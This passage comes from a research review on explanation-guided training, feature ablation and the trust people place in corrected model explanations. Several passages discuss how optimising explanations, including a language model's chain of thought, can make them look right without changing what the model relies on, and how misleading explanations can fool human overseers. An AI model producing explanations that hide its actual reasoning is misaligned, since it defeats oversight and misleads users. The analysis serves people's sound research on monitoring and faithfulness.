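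Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they subtracted a direction found with labelled answers, rather than GRASP's own pattern. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two. With GRASP, it stayed at 0.0% for three passes.

### Acting on the computation

Penalising a model's explanations can change them without changing what the model relies on, as Ferreira and colleagues found with attention. A chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before answering, is also an explanation, and training it to look right carries the same risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes keeping automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

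Switching off a feature avoids this problem, because later layers cannot use a signal that is always zero. The guarantee covers only that feature, however, and the same concept may also appear elsewhere. Suppose that a model represents each biography with three numbers,

$$(3g,\; 0.5g,\; t)$$

where $g$ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and $t$ is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors. Someone who finds the first number and sets it to zero has removed the strongest sign of gender. But a classifier that multiplies the second number by 6 gets exactly the same signal back, and if all the nurses in the training data are women, the labels give it no reason not to.

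There is some evidence that real models are like this. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) tested several ways of locating gender and profession in BERT's activations and measured how much information about each concept remained outside the located part. This leakage increased noticeably for both concepts after fine-tuning on profession classification. A sparse autoencoder also leaves a remainder, $\varepsilon$, that people cannot inspect. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

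Models built on named concepts can also leak information about a removed concept. If the table in CLEVR-Hans gave grey cubes a score of 0.97 for "large" and other cubes 0.92, the second part of the model could still use the size column to distinguish grey cubes from the others after the colour column was deleted. Training both parts together on the class labels would encourage such differences, because they help to predict the class.

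Labels can also go out of date. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed a model's activations so much that features identified beforehand no longer meant the same thing, and still switching them off severely damaged the model's predictions. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) avoids this by freezing every layer up to the one where the autoencoder sits and training only the later layers.

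Their model reads discharge notes from intensive care and predicts whether the patient will die within 30 days. The disfavoured features are signs of how a note was written, such as templates, separators and repeated boilerplate. The model subtracts their contributions,

$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{j\in\text{artefacts}} z_j d_j$$

where $z_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ and $d_j$ its direction. Everything the autoencoder could not reproduce passes through unchanged. Mu and Chen value this because it preserves medical information that the dictionary missed, but it also preserves any trace of the templates that the dictionary missed.

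The reported predictions are better than those from ordinary fine-tuning of the same models. The test notes come from the same database as the training notes, so the gain doesn't show that the model would do better at a hospital with different note templates.

Their autoencoders have at least 8,192 features, compared with the 67 that Marks and colleagues read themselves, so a language model labels them. It is given the passages that activate each feature most and classifies the feature as medically relevant or not. Some features would be hard for anyone to label. A heading such as "Family meeting" belongs to a template, but if doctors hold these meetings mainly when a patient is close to death, a feature for the heading also carries medical information. Labelling that feature an artefact would remove a warning sign from every note.

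## Four kinds of guidance against three kinds of shortcut

Switching off an internal feature changes a model's computation directly, but penalising an explanation may change little besides the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these outcomes. They tested four kinds of guidance against three kinds of shortcut, and measured the networks' behaviour separately from their explanations.

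### Clothes on photographs

Each image shows one of ten types of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, pasted at a random size, angle and position onto a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The network has to name the garment. The researchers pasted the garment in, so they know which pixels it covers, and those pixels form the mask.

They then added one of three shortcuts:

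- **Patch:** a coloured square in the top left corner, much like the sticking plasters in the skin-lesion photographs.
- **Background:** a link between the garment and the subject of the photograph, so that shirts mostly appear in front of ships, for instance.
- **Colour cast:** a tint over the whole image, which imitates differences between scanners or hospitals.

The shortcut matches the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. One set of test images has the same share of matches. In the other, the researchers assigned the shortcut at random, so it matches 10% of the time. At the 95% setting, a network that used only the shortcut would score 95% on the first set and 10% on the second. A control dataset has no shortcut.

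The researchers used ResNet18, a common convolutional network that started from random weights, and a vision transformer already trained on a large collection of photographs. Without guidance, the transformer did better than ResNet18 and had less to gain, but the overall conclusions were the same for both. Most of the detailed results are for ResNet18.

The four objectives came from Ying and colleagues' work on answering questions about images. Two of them, sufficiency and uncertainty, alter the training images. Sufficiency also trains the network on the garment alone, against a plain background, and uncertainty discourages a confident answer when a disc hides the garment. The other two penalise input gradients. Invariance penalises gradients that fall outside the garment, and alignment penalises gradients that don't match its mask. Dembinsky and colleagues tried each objective with five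 penalty weights between 0.05 and 1, and then combined all four.

### Accuracy when the shortcut stops working

Stronger shortcuts raised the unguided network's accuracy on the first test set and lowered it on the randomised one, so the network had learned to use them. Sufficiency helped most, with average gains of up to 4.8 points on the randomised test. Invariance and alignment gave average gains of at most 1.6 points, and uncertainty rarely helped. Guidance made little difference when the shortcut was weak or absent. Several of the gains came with lower accuracy on the images that kept the shortcut, as expected if the network had stopped using it.

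Sufficiency worked best on patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, where cutting out the garment removes the shortcut from the image. This doesn't work for a colour cast, because the tint also covers the garment. The mask doesn't help an attribution penalty either, since a network could put all its attribution on the garment and still use the colour. Colour casts were therefore the hardest shortcut to remove. Invariance and alignment compared better with sufficiency there, but only because sufficiency did worse.

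### Which evidence the network uses

To measure reliance, Dembinsky and colleagues tested the networks on two kinds of artificial image. One shows the garment on a plain background, and the other shows only the shortcut, which always matches the class in this test. They define foreground preference as the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{FG}} - A_{\text{SC}}$$

Some invented figures show how to read it:

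| Network | Garment only | Shortcut only | Foreground preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 35% | 90% | −55 |
| Guided, version A | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| Guided, version B | 20% | 40% | −20 |

Version A gains 45 points in preference, though it is still more accurate with the shortcut alone than with the garment alone. Version B gains 35 points but becomes worse at recognising clothes, so a higher preference doesn't always mean a better network. Dembinsky and colleagues saw something like version B with uncertainty guidance, which sometimes lowered both accuracies, so they read the preference together with the two accuracies behind it.

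In the actual results, unguided networks performed better when shown only the patch than when shown only the garment, even when the patch matched only 50% of the training images. Sufficiency guidance shifted networks towards the garment most reliably, mainly for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

However, the garment-only test favours sufficiency, which trains the network on the same kind of image. Ying and colleagues' results suggest that this practice matters a lot. Their unguided model answered 48.8% of the questions in one dataset correctly when shown only the important regions. Sufficiency raised this to 76.9%, but training on randomly chosen regions raised it almost as much, to 73.6%. Across their models, accuracy on the important regions alone also had a correlation of only 0.33 with shifted accuracy. The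 randomised test is better evidence for sufficiency because its images are complete.

### Where the explanations point

Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility mainly by importance mass, the share of the total attribution that falls on the garment. If the absolute scores add up to 4 and those on the garment add up to 1, the importance mass is 25%.

Invariance and alignment raised plausibility the most, by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency raised it only modestly. A different objective than invariance or alignment improved accuracy the most.

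The gain also depended on the explanation method. Training had used input gradients, so the gain was largest for them and for two related methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. It was smaller and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by showing the network many combinations of regions. As with the guided text classifiers, a gain that depends on the explanation method is weak evidence that the network now relies on different features.

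For input gradients, the gain in plausibility partly follows from the choice of training loss. The invariance loss scales the whole attribution map to a total of 1, then adds up the attribution outside the garment. On any correctly classified image, this sum is one minus the importance mass, so the training loss and the plausibility score measure the same thing.

The scaling also means that a network can improve its score without relying less on the shortcut. Suppose the gradients add up to 3 on the patch and 1 on the garment. If training raises the garment's total to 3 and leaves the patch's unchanged, importance mass rises from 25% to 50%, but the network responds to the patch as strongly as before. Without such scaling, a penalty can instead dampen the network's response to useful features, as Heo and colleagues found.

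### When the explanation moves further than the behaviour

For faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues used the decaying degradation score. This test replaces pixels step by step, once from the highest attribution score to the lowest and once in the opposite order, and checks after each step whether the network still gives its original answer:

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

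$M_i$ is 1 if the model's answer is unchanged after the first $i$ steps of removing the most important pixels, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is defined the same way for the least important pixels. If the explanation is faithful, $M$ should drop early and $L$ should drop late. The weights $w_i$ make early steps count more. For pixel-based methods, each step replaces 5% of the image, so $n = 20$ and the first step counts eight times as much as the eleventh.

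Faithfulness did not consistently improve when accuracy or plausibility did. Invariance and alignment improved it for some gradient-based explanations of ResNet18, but less reliably than they improved plausibility. Sufficiency often reduced it. With backgrounds that matched 95% of the time, sufficiency raised both shifted accuracy and foreground preference, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods.

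The most revealing case is the combined objective on patches that matched 95% of the time. Shifted and garment-only accuracy rose, shortcut-only accuracy fell, and the explanations moved strongly towards the garment. The guidance worked by all these measures, but faithfulness fell across the explanation methods.

Dembinsky and colleagues' interpretation is that the explanation changed more than the behaviour. In an invented example, the patch might account for 80% of the decision and receive 80% of the attribution before guidance, but account for 50% and receive only 20% afterwards. The network would have improved, but its explanation would have become less accurate. The unguided network's explanation could be highly faithful because it pointed at the patch, which the network relied on.

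The score could also have fallen because guidance spread the network's evidence over more pixels, even if the explanations stayed just as faithful. Suppose a network relies only on a patch covering 5% of the image, and its explanation correctly ranks those pixels first. The answer changes at the first step in one order and at the last step in the other, which gives a score of 5.5. Now suppose guidance makes the network rely only on a garment covering 30% of the image, again with a correct ranking, and the answer changes once half of the garment has gone. The score is then 3.6. This effect would not explain the drop for backgrounds, which already cover most of the image, but it makes the patch case less certain.

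### Agreement as a proxy

Dembinsky and colleagues interpret their results through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise it. In an ordinary network, attribution on the garment is some evidence that the network uses the garment. It is much weaker evidence after training has rewarded that attribution directly, because the network may have learned to produce it without using the garment. Ferreira and colleagues likewise describe every attribution technique as only a proxy for faithful attribution.

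The argument is about what a good explanation proves after training, so penalising attributions may still be useful. Dembinsky and colleagues say such penalties can help when the target has a causal basis, as with the stress fields around crack tips.

They suggest testing the argument by training networks towards implausible explanations. If the maps moved to the wrong place while behaviour stayed the same, that would show how far explanations can change without affecting behaviour. A similar control would help to interpret sufficiency, since Ying and colleagues got more than half as much accuracy gain from training on randomly chosen regions as from training on human-chosen ones. Some of the 4.8 points might also come from hiding parts of the image, regardless of which parts are hidden.

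### Altering the data or penalising attributions

Other experiments suggest that altering the images can be more effective than penalising attributions. In Viviano and colleagues' artificial images, the network had to tell one cross from two, and a box in the corner indicated the answer. A network trained on images in which everything except the crosses was shuffled did well when the box became misleading, although its attribution maps still highlighted the box. Penalising gradients moved the maps away from the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best accuracy.

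Heo and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested on the photographs of diseased leaves with the background replaced by its average colour. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% without guidance, 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% with training on altered backgrounds. The penalised network's heat maps stayed on the leaf, as intended, but covered only a small part of it. The comparison somewhat favours training on altered backgrounds, because the test also alters the background.

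Ying and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In their tests, alignment alone raised accuracy on shifted data slightly more than sufficiency alone did. It also raised plausibility from 28.8 to 37.2, while sufficiency lowered it to 16.3. The results may differ because their shortcut was in the wording of the question. Hiding part of the image doesn't change the question, just as cutting out a shirt doesn't change its tint. Altering the data may therefore be better only when it removes the shortcut.

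### How the choice of settings affects the results

Dembinsky and colleagues write in the main text and the captions that they chose the penalty weight with the highest accuracy on the randomised test, using the same images on which they report the gains. In an appendix, they write that they chose it on the validation set. If the first account is right, the reported gains are too high, because each objective had five chances to do well by luck and the unguided network had only one.

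As a rough estimate, suppose an objective has no effect and accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs. The researchers report the median of five runs for each of five weights, so the best median would be about 1.2 points too high on average. That is most of the 1.6-point gain for invariance and alignment, but only a quarter of the 4.8-point gain for sufficiency. The ranking of the objectives is more reliable than the size of any gain, because each objective was tested with the same number of weights.

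The same way of choosing weights produced no noteworthy gain on the control dataset, which is somewhat reassuring. But accuracy can vary more between runs when there is a shortcut. When Viviano and colleagues trained unguided networks to detect enlarged hearts, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.05 with the reversed shortcut and 0.01 without a shortcut.

The guided and unguided networks also differed in when training stopped. The researchers kept the version of each unguided network with the best validation accuracy, but judged guided networks by the full loss, including the guidance. If the validation images contained the shortcut, selecting by accuracy would have favoured unguided versions that used it heavily, and part of the benefit of guidance could come from this difference in selection.

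The attribution penalties may have been too weak. Ross and colleagues recommended making the penalty about as large as the prediction loss, while the invariance loss here was sometimes a hundred times smaller. Dembinsky and colleagues consider their range of weights sufficient because small weights already changed the explanations and larger ones had little further effect, but this shows only that the explanations had stopped changing. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments on text, forcing the explanations to match much more closely changed which words the model relied on, though accuracy fell.

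The conclusion is limited further because input gradients were the only training signal. Ghitu and colleagues instead penalised the largest gradient near each image, and at least one version of their method beat training on altered images on every dataset where they compared the two. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) penalises attributions based on subsets of the input, and reports consistent accuracy gains in image classification and in choosing where a software agent should click. Higher accuracy alone wouldn't show that these models rely on the right evidence. Still, a weak result for plain gradients may not extend to other attribution penalties.

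The benefits of the parts did not simply add up in the combined objective, which often greatly reduced accuracy on images that kept the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues note that they reused the weights chosen for each part separately, so a joint search might have done better. But Ying and colleagues also tuned the weights separately and still got their best results from the combination. The lack of a joint search therefore doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree.

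Finally, artificial images make the masks exact and the shortcuts easy to separate, at least for patches and backgrounds. This probably inflates the results for sufficiency most, because an inexact mask that cut off part of a lesion would remove evidence the network needs. Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, give empirical and theoretical evidence that poor guidance can make a model worse. A real shortcut may also resemble a patch and a colour cast at once. For example, a hospital's scanner may print a label in the corner and change the contrast of the whole image. Keeping only the lesion would remove the label but not the change in contrast.

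## What correcting explanations does to people's trust

People often judge a model by its explanations, so guidance can affect their trust as well as the model. This is a problem if the explanations improve more than the model does, as seems to have happened in some of Dembinsky and colleagues' tests.

Researchers measure trust by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "The system performs reliably", or by recording how often they accept the model's answers. More trust is better only if the model deserves it, so guidance succeeds by this standard when people trust good models more and bad ones less.

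*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures one kind of unwarranted trust:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that the person judged correct}}{\text{all answers that the person judged correct}}$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. Someone who accepts all 100 has a false trust of 20%, and someone who accepts 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones has a false trust of 10%. Someone who accepts only one answer, which happens to be right, has a false trust of 0% but gets almost no use out of the model, so a study should also count the right answers that people reject. False trust also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, someone who accepts everything without checking has a false trust of only 5%.

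### Watching a model learn a rule

Schramowski and colleagues, who corrected the network that detected leaf disease, also ran an online study of trust with 106 people recruited through Facebook and a forum for computer science students. Participants saw 30 black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels, each with an AI's answer and a knowledgeable annotator's label. They knew the correct rule, that an image is positive if its two top corners are white. To simulate learning, the researchers made half of the AI's first ten answers correct, about 70% of the next ten, and all of the last ten.

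Each person saw one of three versions:

- **No explanations** (33 people).
- **Correct explanations** (36 people). Red dots showed the two most relevant pixels, and from the sixth image onwards they marked the top corners.
- **Wrong explanations** (37 people). From the twelfth image onwards, the dots followed a false rule about the two pixels at the top right.

After every ten images, participants rated how much they trusted that the AI had learned the correct rule. At the end, they filled in a longer questionnaire about trust in automation.

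People who saw correct explanations or no explanations trusted the rule more as its accuracy rose. Among people who saw wrong explanations, trust did not change significantly, even though the rule's last ten answers were all correct. On the final questionnaire, this group reported significantly less trust than either of the others. The reported statistics imply that the version people saw accounts for about 17% of the variation in these scores after controlling for familiarity with AI, which is a large effect for this kind of study.

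Correct explanations did not produce significantly more trust than no explanations, so the study is better evidence that wrong explanations reduce trust than that correct ones increase it.

Losing trust in a model that gives right answers for wrong reasons is sensible if the explanations are faithful. All three groups saw the same answers, so the study shows that people believed the explanations. But it cannot show whether they were right to, because there was no real model behind the dots. The participants also knew the rule, so they could recognise a wrong explanation more easily than an expert looking at a newly infected leaf. They watched the explanations improve during the study but had no part in correcting them.

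### Correcting boxes and choosing words

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, studied how correcting a model affects the person who does it. In a 2020 study, they had found that people who corrected a face detector trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who did not. This happened whether the detector's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

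In all three experiments in the 2026 paper, the system was right 80% of the time in every round and never learned from feedback. This separates the effect of giving feedback from the effect of using an improved model.

In the first experiment, 107 online workers reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around faces. Some participants only said whether each result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew new ones. Half were told that the system would update after each round, and waited 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. The rest were told that researchers would use their answers for quality control.

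The other two experiments used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and listed the five words that contributed most to each decision. The researchers reversed the meaning of three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted as evidence for history. One group gave the system no feedback. Another corrected its answers and rated how relevant its words were, and a third also edited the list of words. The second experiment had 144 online workers. The third experiment repeated it with 94 students and varied the order of the passages, in case the original order had affected the results.

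The effect size in the table, generalised eta squared (η²), is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for.

| | Faces | Words, online workers | Words, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of richer feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of richer feedback on perceived accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.389) | Not significant (p = 0.422) |
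| Perceived accuracy over the three rounds | Fell (η² = 0.022) | Rose (η² = 0.166) | Rose (η² = 0.045) |

According to the abstract, richer feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in the face experiment, but the paper's analysis does not support this. Richer feedback had a significant effect only on a question about how the system had changed. People who drew boxes thought it had changed more for the worse than people who only judged the results (η² = 0.037). Two of the four groups in the face experiment are the original participants from the 2020 study, so this evidence is not fully independent of that study.

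In the 2020 groups that the paper reuses, the people who drew boxes were also the ones who believed that the system was updating, so the 2020 study couldn't show whether the drawing or the belief had lowered their opinion of it. In the larger experiment, which includes the new groups, the belief made no significant difference to any measure. Honeycutt and colleagues think that fixing a mistake by hand makes it more memorable, so people overestimate how often mistakes happen.

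They explain the difference between the tasks by how subjective the feedback is. A face is either inside the box or not, so drawing a new box corrects an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words in a passage are most important, so editing the list may seem more like teaching the system to think as they do.

This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The tasks also differ in subject, length and type of explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity separately. A box around a face is arguably part of the answer, while a list of words gives a reason for it. Richer feedback on faces also had such a small effect that the word experiments could easily have missed one of the same size.

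The changes in participants' opinions over time are more relevant to guidance. Participants who reviewed words thought the system was becoming more accurate, although it wasn't. This happened at every level of feedback, even in the group with no reason to expect the system to change. The students also rated the system's words as more relevant in the last round than in the first. If a developer had retrained this classifier between rounds and then asked users whether it had improved, many would have said yes even if the retraining had done nothing.

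### Mistakes early or late in a session

People who correct explanations see them one after another, and a run of bad ones at the start might affect how they judge the rest. Pesenti and colleagues tested this in the two experiments with blurred photographs of faces, where participants could accept or move each box. They measured agreement with the classifier by how much the participant's final box overlapped with the classifier's, and asked participants how accurate and trustworthy the classifier was.

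In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 images, and 60% of the classifier's boxes were correct overall. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. Average trust on a seven-point scale was almost the same in all three groups, at 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11.

People who had seen most of the mistakes early behaved slightly differently. When a box was wrong and the face was hard to find, they agreed with the classifier 19% of the time, measured by overlap, compared with 24% in the other groups. Seeing mistakes early seems to have made them a little more careful without changing what they said about the classifier.

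The second experiment tested order effects between sessions. In the first session, 354 people saw a classifier that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on their group. They were then told that feedback from all users had updated it. In the second session, everyone saw the same images with 60% of the boxes correct. Agreement was between 61% and 63% in every group, and trust did not differ significantly between groups either. The groups' corrections were equally accurate overall, at 78%.

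The researchers suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear about an update. If so, a model that has improved can recover from a bad first impression. However, every group heard about an update before the second session, so there was no comparison group to show whether the announcement was the reason. People may just have judged each box by looking at it.

The participants were able to do that. In the first experiment, their final boxes overlapped with the classifier's by 80% when the classifier was right and 18% when it was wrong. Half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face and the other half missed it completely, so perfect corrections would have overlapped with the wrong boxes by 12.5% on average. The 18% overlap is close to that, so the participants were rarely misled.

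But anyone can see when a box misses a face, whereas a model's reasons are much harder to check. If a heat map highlights a skin lesion while the network relies on the coloured patch beside it, people can't detect the mistake by looking at the photograph.

### A better explanation of the same model

In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) studied explanations that avoid uncertain features. Their model estimated the quality of a wine from five chemical measurements, and participants used it to decide whether to accept or reject the wine. A bar chart showed how much each measurement had raised or lowered the estimate. In some versions of the chart, the researchers shrank the bars for the two uncertain measurements, alcohol and vinegar taint.

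They did this by changing how they fitted the LIME explanation:

$$\sum_{x} c(x)\,\big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \sigma \odot w\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, and $g$ is LIME's linear approximation of it near one wine, with weights $w$. The factor $c(x)$ gives more influence to examples close to that wine, and $\sigma$ lists the uncertainty of each measurement. The penalty shrinks the weights on uncertain measurements. In one example, the bar for alcohol shrank from +2.5 to +1.3, while the bars for some of the certain measurements grew to compensate.

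The formula adjusts only $g$, although it looks like an explanation penalty. The model $f$ relies on alcohol as much as before.

The analysis included 131 people, who each judged 15 wines with each of two versions of the system. Their average trust rose from 1.35 with the ordinary chart to 1.92 with the adjusted one, on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree". Their average number of correct decisions rose from 12.6 to about 13.9 out of 15.

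The better decisions don't show that the extra trust was warranted. Wang and colleagues chose only wines that the model scored on the right side of the threshold, so anyone who followed the model more closely would do better. With wines the model got wrong, the same trust would have led to more mistakes. The researchers say they did not test whether people's trust was appropriate.

The system notified participants of the adjustment and let them switch back to the original chart. The adjusted chart also showed a less uncertain total score, which may have reassured them more than the bars did. Still, one person in a separate interview thought the adjustment would eliminate the uncertainty in the measurements and make the system more accurate. The paper warns that some users may wrongly conclude that certain measurements hardly affect the model.

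In a simulation, the researchers also trained a model with a similar penalty in its own loss, which does discourage it from relying on uncertain measurements. On average, this model's explanations and the original model's adjusted explanations were more than five times closer to each other than to the unadjusted explanations. Someone looking at the bars could therefore hardly tell whether the researchers had changed the model or only its explanation.

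*How do I fool you?* (2019) reports a similar result for deliberately misleading explanations. In the study, 41 domain experts judged a model that used race and gender. Only 10% of those who saw an explanation that included these features trusted the model. Experts who saw explanations without them were very likely to trust the same model. The percentages are rough because so few participants were divided between several versions, but the difference is in the expected direction. The experts had good reason to reject a model that used race, and the explanations that left race out hid that reason from them. A penalty that lowers race's attribution without changing the predictions would mislead people in the same way, even if its designers meant to make the model fairer.

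People may also trust a model more because of information that has little to do with its reasoning. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) compared explanations of a discriminatory model that came with different amounts of extra material, such as accuracy statistics. According to the title, the extra material led to unjustified support. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence, without judging the content of each one. Schramowski's participants clearly judged the content, but their task was simple and they already knew the answer.

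### How to detect unwarranted trust

None of these studies had people correct a real model and then measured both their trust and the model's reliance on the disfavoured feature. Comparing trust before and after guidance would not be enough, because the explanations and the model might both have changed.

A better study would add a group that sees the improved explanations attached to the original model. Suppose 50% of doctors would use a skin-lesion network before guidance and 70% would use it afterwards. If 68% would also use the original network when it came with the guided network's heat maps, then only 2 of the 20 points depend on a change in the network. The researchers would need to measure separately how much each network relies on the patches, for example by covering them and recording how the predictions change.

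If every patched lesion in the study is benign, a network that relies on patches will answer correctly, and a doctor who trusts it will make no mistakes. The study therefore also needs images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a malignant lesion with a patch added. On these images, the researchers could measure false trust and see whether doctors accept fewer of the original network's answers than of the guided network's. On the other images, they could check that doctors don't reject too many right answers.

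Researchers could ask people both how much they trust a network and how often they expect it to be right. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) did this with skin lesions. Members of the public judged 15 cases, rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its quality. The researchers then compared these judgements with the model's actual performance on the same cases. They paid a bonus for accurate estimates, so participants gained nothing by reporting more or less trust than they felt.

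If the participants also correct the explanations, the study needs a group whose corrections don't change the model, as in Honeycutt and colleagues' experiments. People in this group may still believe that the model has improved. The retraining could therefore explain only an increase in trust beyond theirs, and that increase would be warranted only if the tests showed that the model had also changed what it relies on.
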